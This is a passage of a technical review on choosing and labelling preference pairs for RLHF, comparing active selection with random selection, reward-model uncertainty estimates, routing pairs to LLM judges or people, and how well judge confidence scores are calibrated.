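The cleanest result comes from a simulation without people or language models. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos gave 100 imaginary items known values and generated noisy comparisons between them. Their adaptive method, which pairs items whose comparison has an uncertain outcome, recovered the values better than random pairing when comparisons were limited. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. But 100 items have only 4,950 distinct pairs, so by then random pairing had compared each pair three or four times on average. This is very different from a project that labels most pairs once or never. The items also had no features, so the method could not apply what it learned about one item to another.

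Shen and colleagues tested eight acquisition functions on two sets of prompts, about helpfulness and harmlessness, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used a stronger reward model as the annotator, and also used such models as the ground truth for evaluation. Across five random seeds, the two D-optimal methods ranked new answers most accurately and gave the most stable results. The comparison favours selection in one respect, because a reward model gives each answer a single score, so its labels don't include the disagreement that can occur among human annotators.

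Of these studies, only Zhao and Jun's used labels from people, taken from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They trained a linear reward model on embeddings from Gemma 2, adding 50 labels at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out human labels more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four active methods. D-optimal design, which did best in Shen and colleagues' study, started well but then stopped improving, while selection by small margin started slowly and nearly caught up. The reward models trained with Zhao and Jun's rule also picked better answers from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, although some of the confidence intervals for that advantage included zero. Zhao and Jun leave open how much these gains improve the final language model.

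*ActiveUltraFeedback* does measure the final model. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer each prompt, then used an acquisition function to select one pair of answers per prompt. The annotator was again a model, an LLM judge that scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

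| Selection rule | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32B model's answer against a 0.6B model's (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the DPO column and 2 points in the reward-model column as significant. By that standard, selecting the most uncertain pair was worse than random selection for DPO and not significantly different for the reward model. Selecting for the best answers did badly on both, apparently because it tended to pair two strong answers that differed little.

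The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough refers to the large-gap rules. DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules were better than those trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection. These rules reduce only the labelling, because someone still has to generate 30 answers to every prompt. About two-thirds of DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection in the DPO column comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM decides which answers are better. The two methods were level on following instructions.

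DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no labels, yet it had the highest DPO score. This suggests that a router may gain least from human labels on the pairs most useful for DPO. The money for human labels would then be better spent elsewhere, perhaps on training a reward model, where DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection.

### Evidence that random selection is hard to beat

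Oh and colleagues tested a two-stage rule based on Muldrew and colleagues' method. The rule first picks the prompts whose sampled answers have the lowest average log-probability, which tends to favour open-ended requests such as "write a poem" over questions with one short answer. It then picks the pairs with the largest gap between the language model's implied scores. They applied the rule to four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, where the model generates new answers as it trains. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, and they ran each combination of settings with three random seeds.

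No people were involved here either. The annotators were three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5, and the annotator in each setting also determined the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer beat the starting model's. With Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, random selection had the higher win rate every time:

| Annotator and evaluator | Random selection | Active selection |
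|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

On harmlessness prompts labelled by GPT-5-mini, random selection was ahead by 3 to 19 points, depending on the model. With the open reward models, random selection was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, and the results often varied widely between seeds.

The win rate was untrustworthy. In one run with the reward model Beaver as annotator, Gemma-2B's answers became shorter and shorter until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On harmlessness, with Beaver's labels, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random selection but none with active selection. They suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from such collapses. The evidence is weak, because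 a single collapsed run can dominate a three-run average and because active selection did worse in another case. On general instructions with the weakest reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this twentyfold overhead hard to justify, but that depends on the price of the labels. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour (an assumed price), the additional 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle. That is as much as 190 labels at a tenth of a cent each, but much less than a single human label at $1.30. In either case, the overhead is worthwhile only if active selection reduces the number of labels needed.

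In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in other active methods. They compared ActiveDPO and APO with random selection on three datasets and three language models, using 1,800 labels from reward models each time. ActiveDPO had a lower average reward than random selection in seven of the nine comparisons, and APO did in five. Many of the differences were tiny, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations, not variation between training runs.

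### What could explain the difference

The acquisition function alone cannot explain the conflict, because the rules that beat random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and the rule that mostly lost to it in *Random Is Hard to Beat* all select pairs with a large gap. But the candidate pools were very different. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used answers from 30 models of widely varying quality, so a random pair could easily contain two similar answers while a much more instructive pair was available. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used answers from one small model, so there was probably much less to gain by choosing carefully.

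The gaps also came from different places. Oh and colleagues used the scores implied by the language model that they were training, so a large gap meant that the model already strongly favoured one answer. If that gap is 3 and the label agrees with it, the gradient with respect to the gap is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which the model has no preference. Melikidze and colleagues took the gap from a separate ensemble of reward models. The language model might not yet have favoured the better answer, in which case the label could still change it a great deal. Neither paper tests this explanation, but Vu and colleagues' own method fits it. Their score is

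$$|q-p|\times\text{novelty}$$

where q is the probability of preferring A that the language model implies, p is an estimate of the probability that the annotator will choose A, and novelty measures how little earlier labels cover the same direction of change. This had the highest average reward in all nine comparisons, though the gains were small on two of the three datasets.

Oh and colleagues put more weight on the strength of the starting model, arguing that modern models need so little steering that random pairs are enough. That may be true of their models, but the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* was about as large as their largest and still benefited greatly from large gaps. It had more room to improve, though, because it started at only 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and learned from the answers of other models, some of them much stronger. Neither study trained a language model with more than 8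 billion parameters.

Some of the conflict may come from how the methods were evaluated. When GPT-5-mini labelled the harmlessness prompts, random selection had the better win rate for all three models, but active selection had the better benchmark accuracy for all three. Reporting only one of these measures would have made one method look clearly better. The task also matters, and a rule that fails in DPO may still be useful for training a reward model. InfoMax was no worse than random selection for reward model training in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and Shen and colleagues' positive results are all for reward models.

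A further problem with selecting by entropy is that, with human annotators, some pairs are uncertain only because people disagree. Vu and colleagues' score avoids this in principle. For the poems, q and p are both 0.5, so their score is zero, while entropy is at its maximum because the label is as unpredictable as it can be. The problem may be smaller in practice, since Zhang and colleagues found that small score gaps did not single out the pairs that divided annotators. Neither the experiments with model annotators nor Zhao and Jun's, which had only one stored human label per pair, can settle the question. A project could test this by choosing half of its first batch at random and half with the acquisition function, then buying several labels for each pair. If people disagree more often about the selected half and it trains no better model, the project is spending money on pairs that are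 uncertain only because people disagree.

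## Sending pairs to a judge when the reward model is uncertain

A router uses the same kind of uncertainty estimate as active learning, but uses it to decide whether to keep the label the reward model has just produced or get another from a stronger judge. A good estimate for this purpose is high on pairs that the reward model gets wrong and the judge would get right.

### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

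The uncertainty estimate that takes the least compute is the margin, |r(A) − r(B)|, because it needs only the scores the reward model already produces. A small margin doesn't show why the scores are close, and a model can also produce a large margin on a pair unlike anything in its training data. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested the margin as a routing signal for an LLM judge that scores answers, with more reliable scores available for only a quarter of 500 prompts. Routing by margin achieved 5% of the gain available to a perfect router. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score, and routing the prompts with the widest intervals, achieved 26%.

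An ensemble's uncertainty estimate is the spread of its members' predictions. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. On data like the training set, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose differently more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Models from the same pretraining run were more alike, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning takes much less compute to train but will tend to understate the uncertainty.

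Even in the more varied ensembles, members shared some errors. When the researchers trained a language model against one of these ensembles, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training against each of three of the five members on its own had the same effect. A router based on disagreement would probably have kept the ensemble's labels on those answers.

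Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model by repeating the prediction several times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it shares a weakness with ensembles: far from the training data, every version of the model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so the spread stays small where the predictions are least reliable.

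The remaining approach measures how far a pair lies from the training data. The uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the vector that represents the input in the model's last layer and H summarizes the directions that the training data covers. This approach needs only one model and one prediction.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared dropout, two kinds of ensemble, and a distance-based method called a Bayesian linear head, using three training sets and models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The linear head came first in most settings but lost to an ensemble on one of the three training sets, and the researchers declined to name a winner. For methods that keep the underlying language model frozen, whether that model had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. These tests measured only accuracy and calibration, not what happens when a router acts on the estimates.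 *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested ensemble disagreement as a way to choose training pairs from real human comparisons and found no significant improvement.

### The trouble with scoring answers one at a time

Suppose two reward models score the answers about the dialysis dose. One gives A 2.0 and B 1.0, and the other gives A 7.0 and B 6.0. Both predict that 73% of people prefer A, so they agree completely on the preference. But the standard deviation of A's score is 3.5, which would suggest serious disagreement.

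This can happen because preference labels determine only the difference between two scores. Adding any number C(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer gives

$$[r(A)+C(x)]-[r(B)+C(x)]=r(A)-r(B)$$

so the predicted preference and the training loss stay the same. Each model in an ensemble can settle on a different C(x), and the spread of its scores then partly measures this arbitrary choice.

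Eisenstein and colleagues correct for this by adding a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so both models in the example would end up with scores near 0.5 and −0.5. Training on ratings of single answers also fixes the scale. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) does this with HelpSteer2's ratings. Each of its models predicts a mean and a variance for qualities such as helpfulness. The variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the largest difference between three such models' predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. But projects often have only comparisons, because good ratings take more work to collect.

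Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a pairwise model, which reads both answers together and returns a single number, the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to that number would change the predicted preference, so the training data determines its value. Choosing the better answer becomes a classification problem, so uncertainty methods for classifiers apply directly.

An ensemble can also remedy this by measuring disagreement about the difference r(A) − r(B), where C(x) cancels. The 2022 study did something similar by comparing the predicted probabilities. The pairwise model also takes more compute on large groups of answers. Ten answers need ten scores from an ordinary reward model but make 45 pairs, or 90 inputs if the pairwise model reads each pair in both orders.

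### The Gaussian-process router

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They included each pair in both orders so that the model would not learn to favour a position, and weighted strong preferences up to three times as much as slight ones.

The uncertainty estimate comes from a method called the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). It works in four steps.

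1. The model reads the prompt and both answers and represents them as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps to keep unlike pairs apart in h. Xu and colleagues applied it only to the final block of the network, so distances in h are at best a rough guide to how different two pairs are.

2. A layer with fixed random weights W and b turns h into 4,096 features, φ, each proportional to the cosine of one entry of Wh + b. Pairs with similar h get similar features. A weighted sum of the features, g, is the raw reward difference. This approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its data.

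3. After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix Σ that records which directions the training pairs covered:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

Here p_i is the predicted probability for training pair i, I is the identity matrix, and τ = 0.001 keeps the matrix invertible. Apart from that small term, this is the information matrix of D-optimal design, with φ in place of the difference between two answers' features.

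4. For a new pair, the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

with λ = 10. The minimum is 1, and u grows as the pair's features point in directions that the training data covered less.

Suppose φ has length 1 and lies in a direction that 40 training pairs share, each with p = 0.5. In that direction, Σ⁻¹ is about 40 × 0.25 = 10, so φᵀΣφ is 0.1 and u is √2 ≈ 1.41. With 400 such pairs, u falls to 1.05. A router with a threshold of 1.40 would send the pair to the judge in the first case and keep the reward model's label in the second. Easy pairs, where p is near 0 or 1, add less to Σ⁻¹. At p = 0.95 the weight is about 0.05 instead of 0.25, so it takes about five times as many pairs to lower u by the same amount, and the router may send the judge some pairs that are both familiar and easy.

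The model's final estimate of the reward difference is g/u. Dividing by u never changes which answer scores higher. If g is 2 and u is 1.41, the estimate shrinks to 1.41 and the probability that A is preferred drops from 0.88 to 0.80.

The router compares u with the threshold and ignores the margin g. If the training data contained many pairs like the goldfish poems, g would be near 0 and u near 1 for such a pair, and the router would keep the reward model's near-tie. A dosing pair with an unfamiliar drug would go to the judge even if g were large. This rule follows the argument that a judge can supply missing knowledge but cannot settle a matter of taste. According to *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), most papers on routing between LLMs don't separate these two sources of uncertainty.

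### Turning the verdict into a training signal

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. They gave it six criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and safety, and told it to return a verdict of A, B or a tie, with ties only for answers it could not tell apart. To get a number for training, they converted any win for A, however narrow, into a reward difference of 2, any win for B into −2 and a tie into 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence in the verdict.

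These differences go straight into policy-gradient training, which makes a language model more likely to repeat its better answers. For each prompt the model writes K answers, and answer i's advantage (how strongly training reinforces it) is its average reward difference from the others:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(i,j)$$

Here d(i, j) is g/u for a pair the router keeps and the judge's score of 2, 0 or −2 for a pair it sends to the judge. Suppose the reward model puts an answer 0.5 and 1.0 ahead of two rivals and 0.4 behind a third. The answer's advantage is (0.5 + 1.0 − 0.4)/3, or about 0.37. If the third comparison goes to the judge and the answer wins, the advantage more than triples to (0.5 + 1.0 + 2)/3, or about 1.17.

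### Accuracy for a given number of judge calls

Xu and colleagues tested the router on RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs). For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Threshold for u | RewardBench: judged | By u | At random | RM-Bench: judged | By u | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 87.3% | – | 0% | 68.0% | – |
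| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Judge only | 100% | 92.3% | – | 100% | 88.1% | – |

On RewardBench, judging every pair scored 5.0 points higher than using no judge. At the largest budget, routing by u gained 4.3 of those points, while random routing gained 1.8. On RM-Bench, judging every pair added 20.1 points, and at the same budget routing by u gained 13.9 of them and random routing 9.1. With 2% of pairs judged, routing by u improved each benchmark by only 0.7 points, and random routing did almost as well on RM-Bench.

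The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. With 24.1% of RewardBench judged, the run took 540 seconds for pairs chosen by u and 361 seconds for random pairs, compared with 107 seconds for the reward model alone. Even so, routing by u reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. At the largest budget, routing by u took 609 seconds, a little over half the time it takes to judge every pair. On RM-Bench, the largest budget raised the running time from 518 to 3,007 seconds.

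Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from questions with checkable answers. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat. Chat is closest to the preferences a labelling project usually wants, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored only 76.8% on it.

Using both models can be better than using either alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the reward model scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%, but routing between them scored 98.3%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar benefit with newer models. On the HelpSteer2 pairs that its router left to a cheap model, that model was 3.0 points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the expensive judges tested, so escalating those pairs would have cost more and made the labels worse.

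The exception was RewardBench's safety section. With 42.5% of pairs judged, random routing scored 91.6% there and routing by u scored 90.0%, barely above the 89.4% of the reward model alone. Xu and colleagues report only one figure for each random budget, so part of the difference may be luck. But we would also expect this result if the reward model's safety mistakes were on pairs similar to its training data. If the training labels consistently favour the wrong kind of refusal, adding more of them will lower u without correcting the mistake.

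### Does the trained model improve?

Xu and colleagues tested whether better labels produce a better language model by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four answers each, or about 117,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4, the starting model won 24.5% of comparisons. Training with the reward model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 6.6% or 9.0% of pairs to the judge gave 28.9%, and sending 18.3% gave 29.8%.

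The router's best result is 1.7 points above training without a judge, but the confidence intervals overlap substantially (27.6% to 31.7% against 26.2% to 29.7%). Random routing gave 26.5%, 27.7% and 28.5%, so it did worse than no judge at the two smaller budgets. That is odd if the judge is more accurate than the reward model. It could be chance variation between training runs, or the judge's coarse verdicts of 2 and −2 could be hurting training on pairs where the reward model's finer estimate was good. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the router's best result was 26.5%, compared with 25.4% without a judge and 26.0% for the best random run.

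There is therefore good evidence that u identifies pairs on which DeepSeek-R1 corrects this reward model, but only weak evidence that these corrections noticeably improve the language model.

### What the comparison leaves open

Xu and colleagues never tested a router that uses the margin, so their results don't show that u is the better signal. Their main reason for preferring u is that a margin router would waste judge calls on pairs like the goldfish poems. RewardBench and RM-Bench couldn't have tested this because every pair in them has one correct answer. A fair test would need pairs with several human labels each, including many on which people split.

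Routers that use a cheap model's confidence in its verdict, which is closer to a margin than to u, can work well on pairs with a correct answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) paired GPT-6 with JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns a decision without written reasoning. Its router escalated 31% of 1,610 held-out pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On harder sets of correctness questions, it had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. Of eight candidates for the cheap model, only JEV stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both main benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each. The later *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) notes that the routing works less well on pairs whose style favours the worse answer.

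Xu and colleagues also trained their reward model on fewer than 7,000 pairs, which left plenty of room for improvement. Lou and colleagues list an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-RM, at 92.5% on RewardBench and their own at 92.9%. Both scores are above the 92.3% of DeepSeek-R1 in Xu and colleagues' test, so a judge of that quality would have added little to either model's overall accuracy on RewardBench. But the leading reward model that scored 46.6% on the hard part of RM-Bench is also from the Skywork family. A project should compare its reward model and its judge on its own pairs before adopting a router.

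Some developers no longer have a low-compute reward model that could send uncertain pairs to a judge. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 replaced score-based reward models with written judgements from the language model being trained, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes its own marking scheme and compares answers in a tournament. For these developers, the equivalent decision is how much the judge should reason about each pair. In *CAMEL* (2026), for example, one model gives a quick verdict and reconsiders it only when its confidence is low.

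A project can also respond to uncertainty without consulting a judge or annotator. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept prompts unlike the reward model's training data out of RLHF, because including them often made training unstable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the influence of uncertain scores. In its example, four answers to a request for a brief tip include a good one scored 8 and a long, repetitive one scored 20. The 20 raises the average to 9, so ordinary training discourages the good answer. The paper's reward model predicts an interval for each score, and answers with wide intervals count for less. The guarantee behind those intervals assumes that new answers resemble the ones used for calibration, which becomes less true as the language model changes. Both approaches are cheap, but neither produces the labels for unfamiliar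 pairs that a dataset builder may need.

Another option is to spend more on the judge itself. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) found that sending answers with inconsistent scores to a stronger judge improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, but that giving the judge task-specific criteria and averaging several of its scores was more cost-effective.

### Sending the same pairs to people

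In Xu and colleagues' experiments, LLMs rather than people labelled the routed pairs, and LLMs also evaluated the trained models. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as an extension, which would change the source of those labels as well as their price.

Human annotators are too slow to label these pairs during training. At the lowest threshold, each batch of 256 prompts sent about 276 pairs to the judge. One annotator, taking one to two hours per 100 labels, would need roughly three to five and a half hours to label them before the model could take its next training step. Over the whole run, labeling all 21,363 pairs once would cost nearly $28,000 at $1.30 per label, compared with about $214 for a judge at one cent per pair.

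Human labels could recover their cost if the reward model were retrained on them. In Xu and colleagues' system, the judge's verdict affects one training step but isn't used to update the reward model, so a similar pair goes to the judge again. If people labelled 60 more pairs in the direction that had only 40, and the features stayed the same, u would fall from 1.41 to 1.18, below a threshold of 1.40, and the router would stop escalating such pairs. The reward model could also be retrained on the judge's labels, but it would then learn the judge's biases.

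A single annotator's choice should also get less weight than the judge's did. If an annotator picks the majority's answer 80% of the time, and nothing else is known about the pair, one vote supports a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, instead of 2.

A high uncertainty u shows that the reward model lacks relevant data, but it doesn't show that a person would do better than the judge. Many of the RM-Bench pairs that benefited from escalation were mathematics problems, on which the judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 95.7%. A typical crowdworker would probably do worse at over a hundred times the price. Pairs with a low u can also need human labels, for example when the reward model has learned a biased rule about refusals or when the project wants to know how opinion divides on two poems. A router that includes people therefore needs to estimate the judge's reliability as well as the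 reward model's. Xu and colleagues propose a second stage that uses the judge's uncertainty, but they didn't build it.

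## Measuring how far an LLM judge's confidence can be trusted

A router can use a confidence score to estimate how reliable an LLM judge is on each pair. Several methods produce such a score, and a judge that looks certain under one can look undecided under another.

### Ways to get a confidence score

Suppose a judge reads the two answers about stale bread and picks A. The quickest confidence score is the probability of the chosen label. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that it could write next, so if the judge assigns 0.97 to the letter A and 0.03 to B, its confidence is 0.97. This takes one call, but the probabilities may not be available for closed models. Stated confidence, a number the judge writes when prompted for one, works with any judge.

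Another method is to run the judge several times with some randomness and count the verdicts. If eight of ten runs pick A, the confidence is 0.8. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses a flip rate, which is higher when repeated verdicts are less stable. Repeated runs can't reveal a consistent bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

Swapping the order of the answers can. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, average the probabilities from the two orders:

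$$\bar p=\tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}})$$

Here p_first is the judge's probability of preferring A when A comes first, and p_second is the probability when A comes second. If these are 0.97 and 0.25, the average is 0.61, so the judge still picks A but with much less confidence than when A came first. A simpler version only checks whether the two verdicts agree.

An LLM judge can be highly confident in a preference that depends on the order of the options. In a test on search results, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined pairs where the judge's preference reversed when the order was swapped. On about 75% of these pairs, the judge was more than 95% confident in both orders.

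The last signal, agreement among simulated annotators, comes from changing the examples in the prompt.

### Calibration error and AUROC

Two numbers describe how good a confidence score is. Take an invented judge that labels 100 pairs:

| Confidence | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

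Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each band:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m|$$

For this judge, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. The result depends on where the bands begin and end, a weakness that Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also objects that the average does not account for the thresholds that matter in practice. If a router accepted only the top band, the judge's confidence would imply that 5% of the labels were wrong, but the actual figure would be 20%.

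AUROC here is the chance that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has 73 correct verdicts and 27 wrong ones, which gives 1,971 pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in 848 pairs and ties in 685, so the AUROC is (848 + 342.5)/1,971, or 0.60, compared with an expected 0.5 for random confidence scores.

For a router, AUROC matters more than calibration error, because calibration is easier to repair. If the owner replaces the reported confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.65 with the observed accuracies of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the calibration error on these pairs drops to zero, but the pairs stay in the same order and the AUROC is still 0.60. A judge that reported its overall accuracy of 0.73 for every pair would also have no calibration error, but the router would have no basis for choosing which pairs to escalate.

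### Simulated Annotators

People usually trust a human label more when several annotators agree on it. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) imitate a panel of annotators with a single model. Their prompt shows the judge five pairs with one annotator's choices and asks it to predict that annotator's choice on a new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other annotators and average the five probabilities. If the prompts give A probabilities of 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.35 and 0.28, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.68, although the first prompt alone would have given 0.97.

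They tested the method on human comparisons of chatbot answers from AlpacaEval and of summaries from TL;DR, leaving out ties.

| Judge and signal | AlpacaEval: ECE | AUROC | TL;DR: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4-turbo, stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4-turbo, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
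| GPT-4-turbo, Simulated Annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B, label probability | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.306 | 0.613 |
| Mistral-7B, Simulated Annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.654 |

For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, Simulated Annotators reduced the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. On TL;DR, calibration improved even more, but the AUROC rose by only 0.024.

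In the row with random labels, Jung and colleagues kept the example pairs but assigned the annotators' choices by coin flip. On AlpacaEval, this alone produced 85% of the improvement in calibration and 78% of the improvement in AUROC. Most of the benefit there seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people. This helps projects without records of individual annotators, and examples with majority labels did almost as well as the full method (0.106 and 0.718).

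Five prompts also cost about five times as much as one. Jung and colleagues used the method in a chain of increasingly expensive judges, with a target of 85% human agreement. Going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost of the API calls.

### What an AUROC near 0.7 means for a router

With an AUROC of 0.723, a wrong verdict still has the higher confidence in about 28% of comparisons with a correct one. To see what this does to a dataset, take GPT-4-turbo's accuracy of 73.4% on AlpacaEval and assume that the scores for correct and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width. A router that escalates the least confident pairs would then get roughly these results:

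| Pairs escalated | Judge's mistakes escalated | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73% |
| 20% | 39% | 80% |
| 50% | 73% | 86% |

Escalating 20% or 50% of the pairs at random would catch only that share of the mistakes and leave the accepted labels 73% accurate, so the confidence score is well worth using. But even after people have labelled half of the pairs, about one in seven accepted labels is wrong. About half of the first 20% of pairs sent to people already had the right label from the judge.

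Part of the problem is noise in the human labels used for the test. If people split 6–4 on a pair, another small panel could easily produce the opposite majority. No confidence score can predict which panel the researchers happened to recruit, so even an ideal score would have an AUROC below 1 on such data.

### The pairs a judge declines

Jung and colleagues tested whether people disagree more on the pairs where LLM judges have low confidence. They had three to five people label each of 600 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots. They compared the pairs that their judges accepted with those they declined at a target of 90% human agreement. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the majority label on accepted pairs, compared with 81.5% on declined ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in the relative length of their answers or in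 how many words the answers shared.

An agreement of 81.5% is weaker than it seems, because chance agreement is also high. If three people label each pair by flipping coins, an average of 75% of them will choose the majority label, since the share for any pair is either two-thirds or 100%. If every pair in the study had three labels, two randomly chosen annotators would have agreed on 63% of the declined pairs and 80% of the accepted ones.

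When the judge declines to label a pair, one human label is weak evidence of what most people prefer. A router that treats that single label as the truth may just replace the judge's uncertain label with a human one that is also uncertain and far more expensive. The router should be prepared to buy more labels for such pairs or record how the annotators split.

But low confidence on a particular pair doesn't show that people disagree about it. The share of annotators choosing the majority label varied widely among both accepted and declined pairs, with standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.18, roughly twice the gap between the two averages. Some declined pairs will be like the goldfish poems, where people disagree, and others will be like the dialysis dose, where one pharmacist's label would be enough.

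### Later tests of the same signals

Badshah and colleagues compared all of these signals except repeated sampling, using four open models as judges and 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks. The AUROC figures for Qwen2.5-14B were:

| Signal | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.450 | 0.502 | 0.476 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.608 |
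| Agreement after swapping | 0.679 | 0.704 | 0.680 |
| Label probability | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.697 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.744 |

Averaging over both orders did best and needs only two calls, but its advantage over the plain label probability was much larger for this judge than for the other three, where it was below 0.03. Stated confidence was no better than guessing for any of the four judges.

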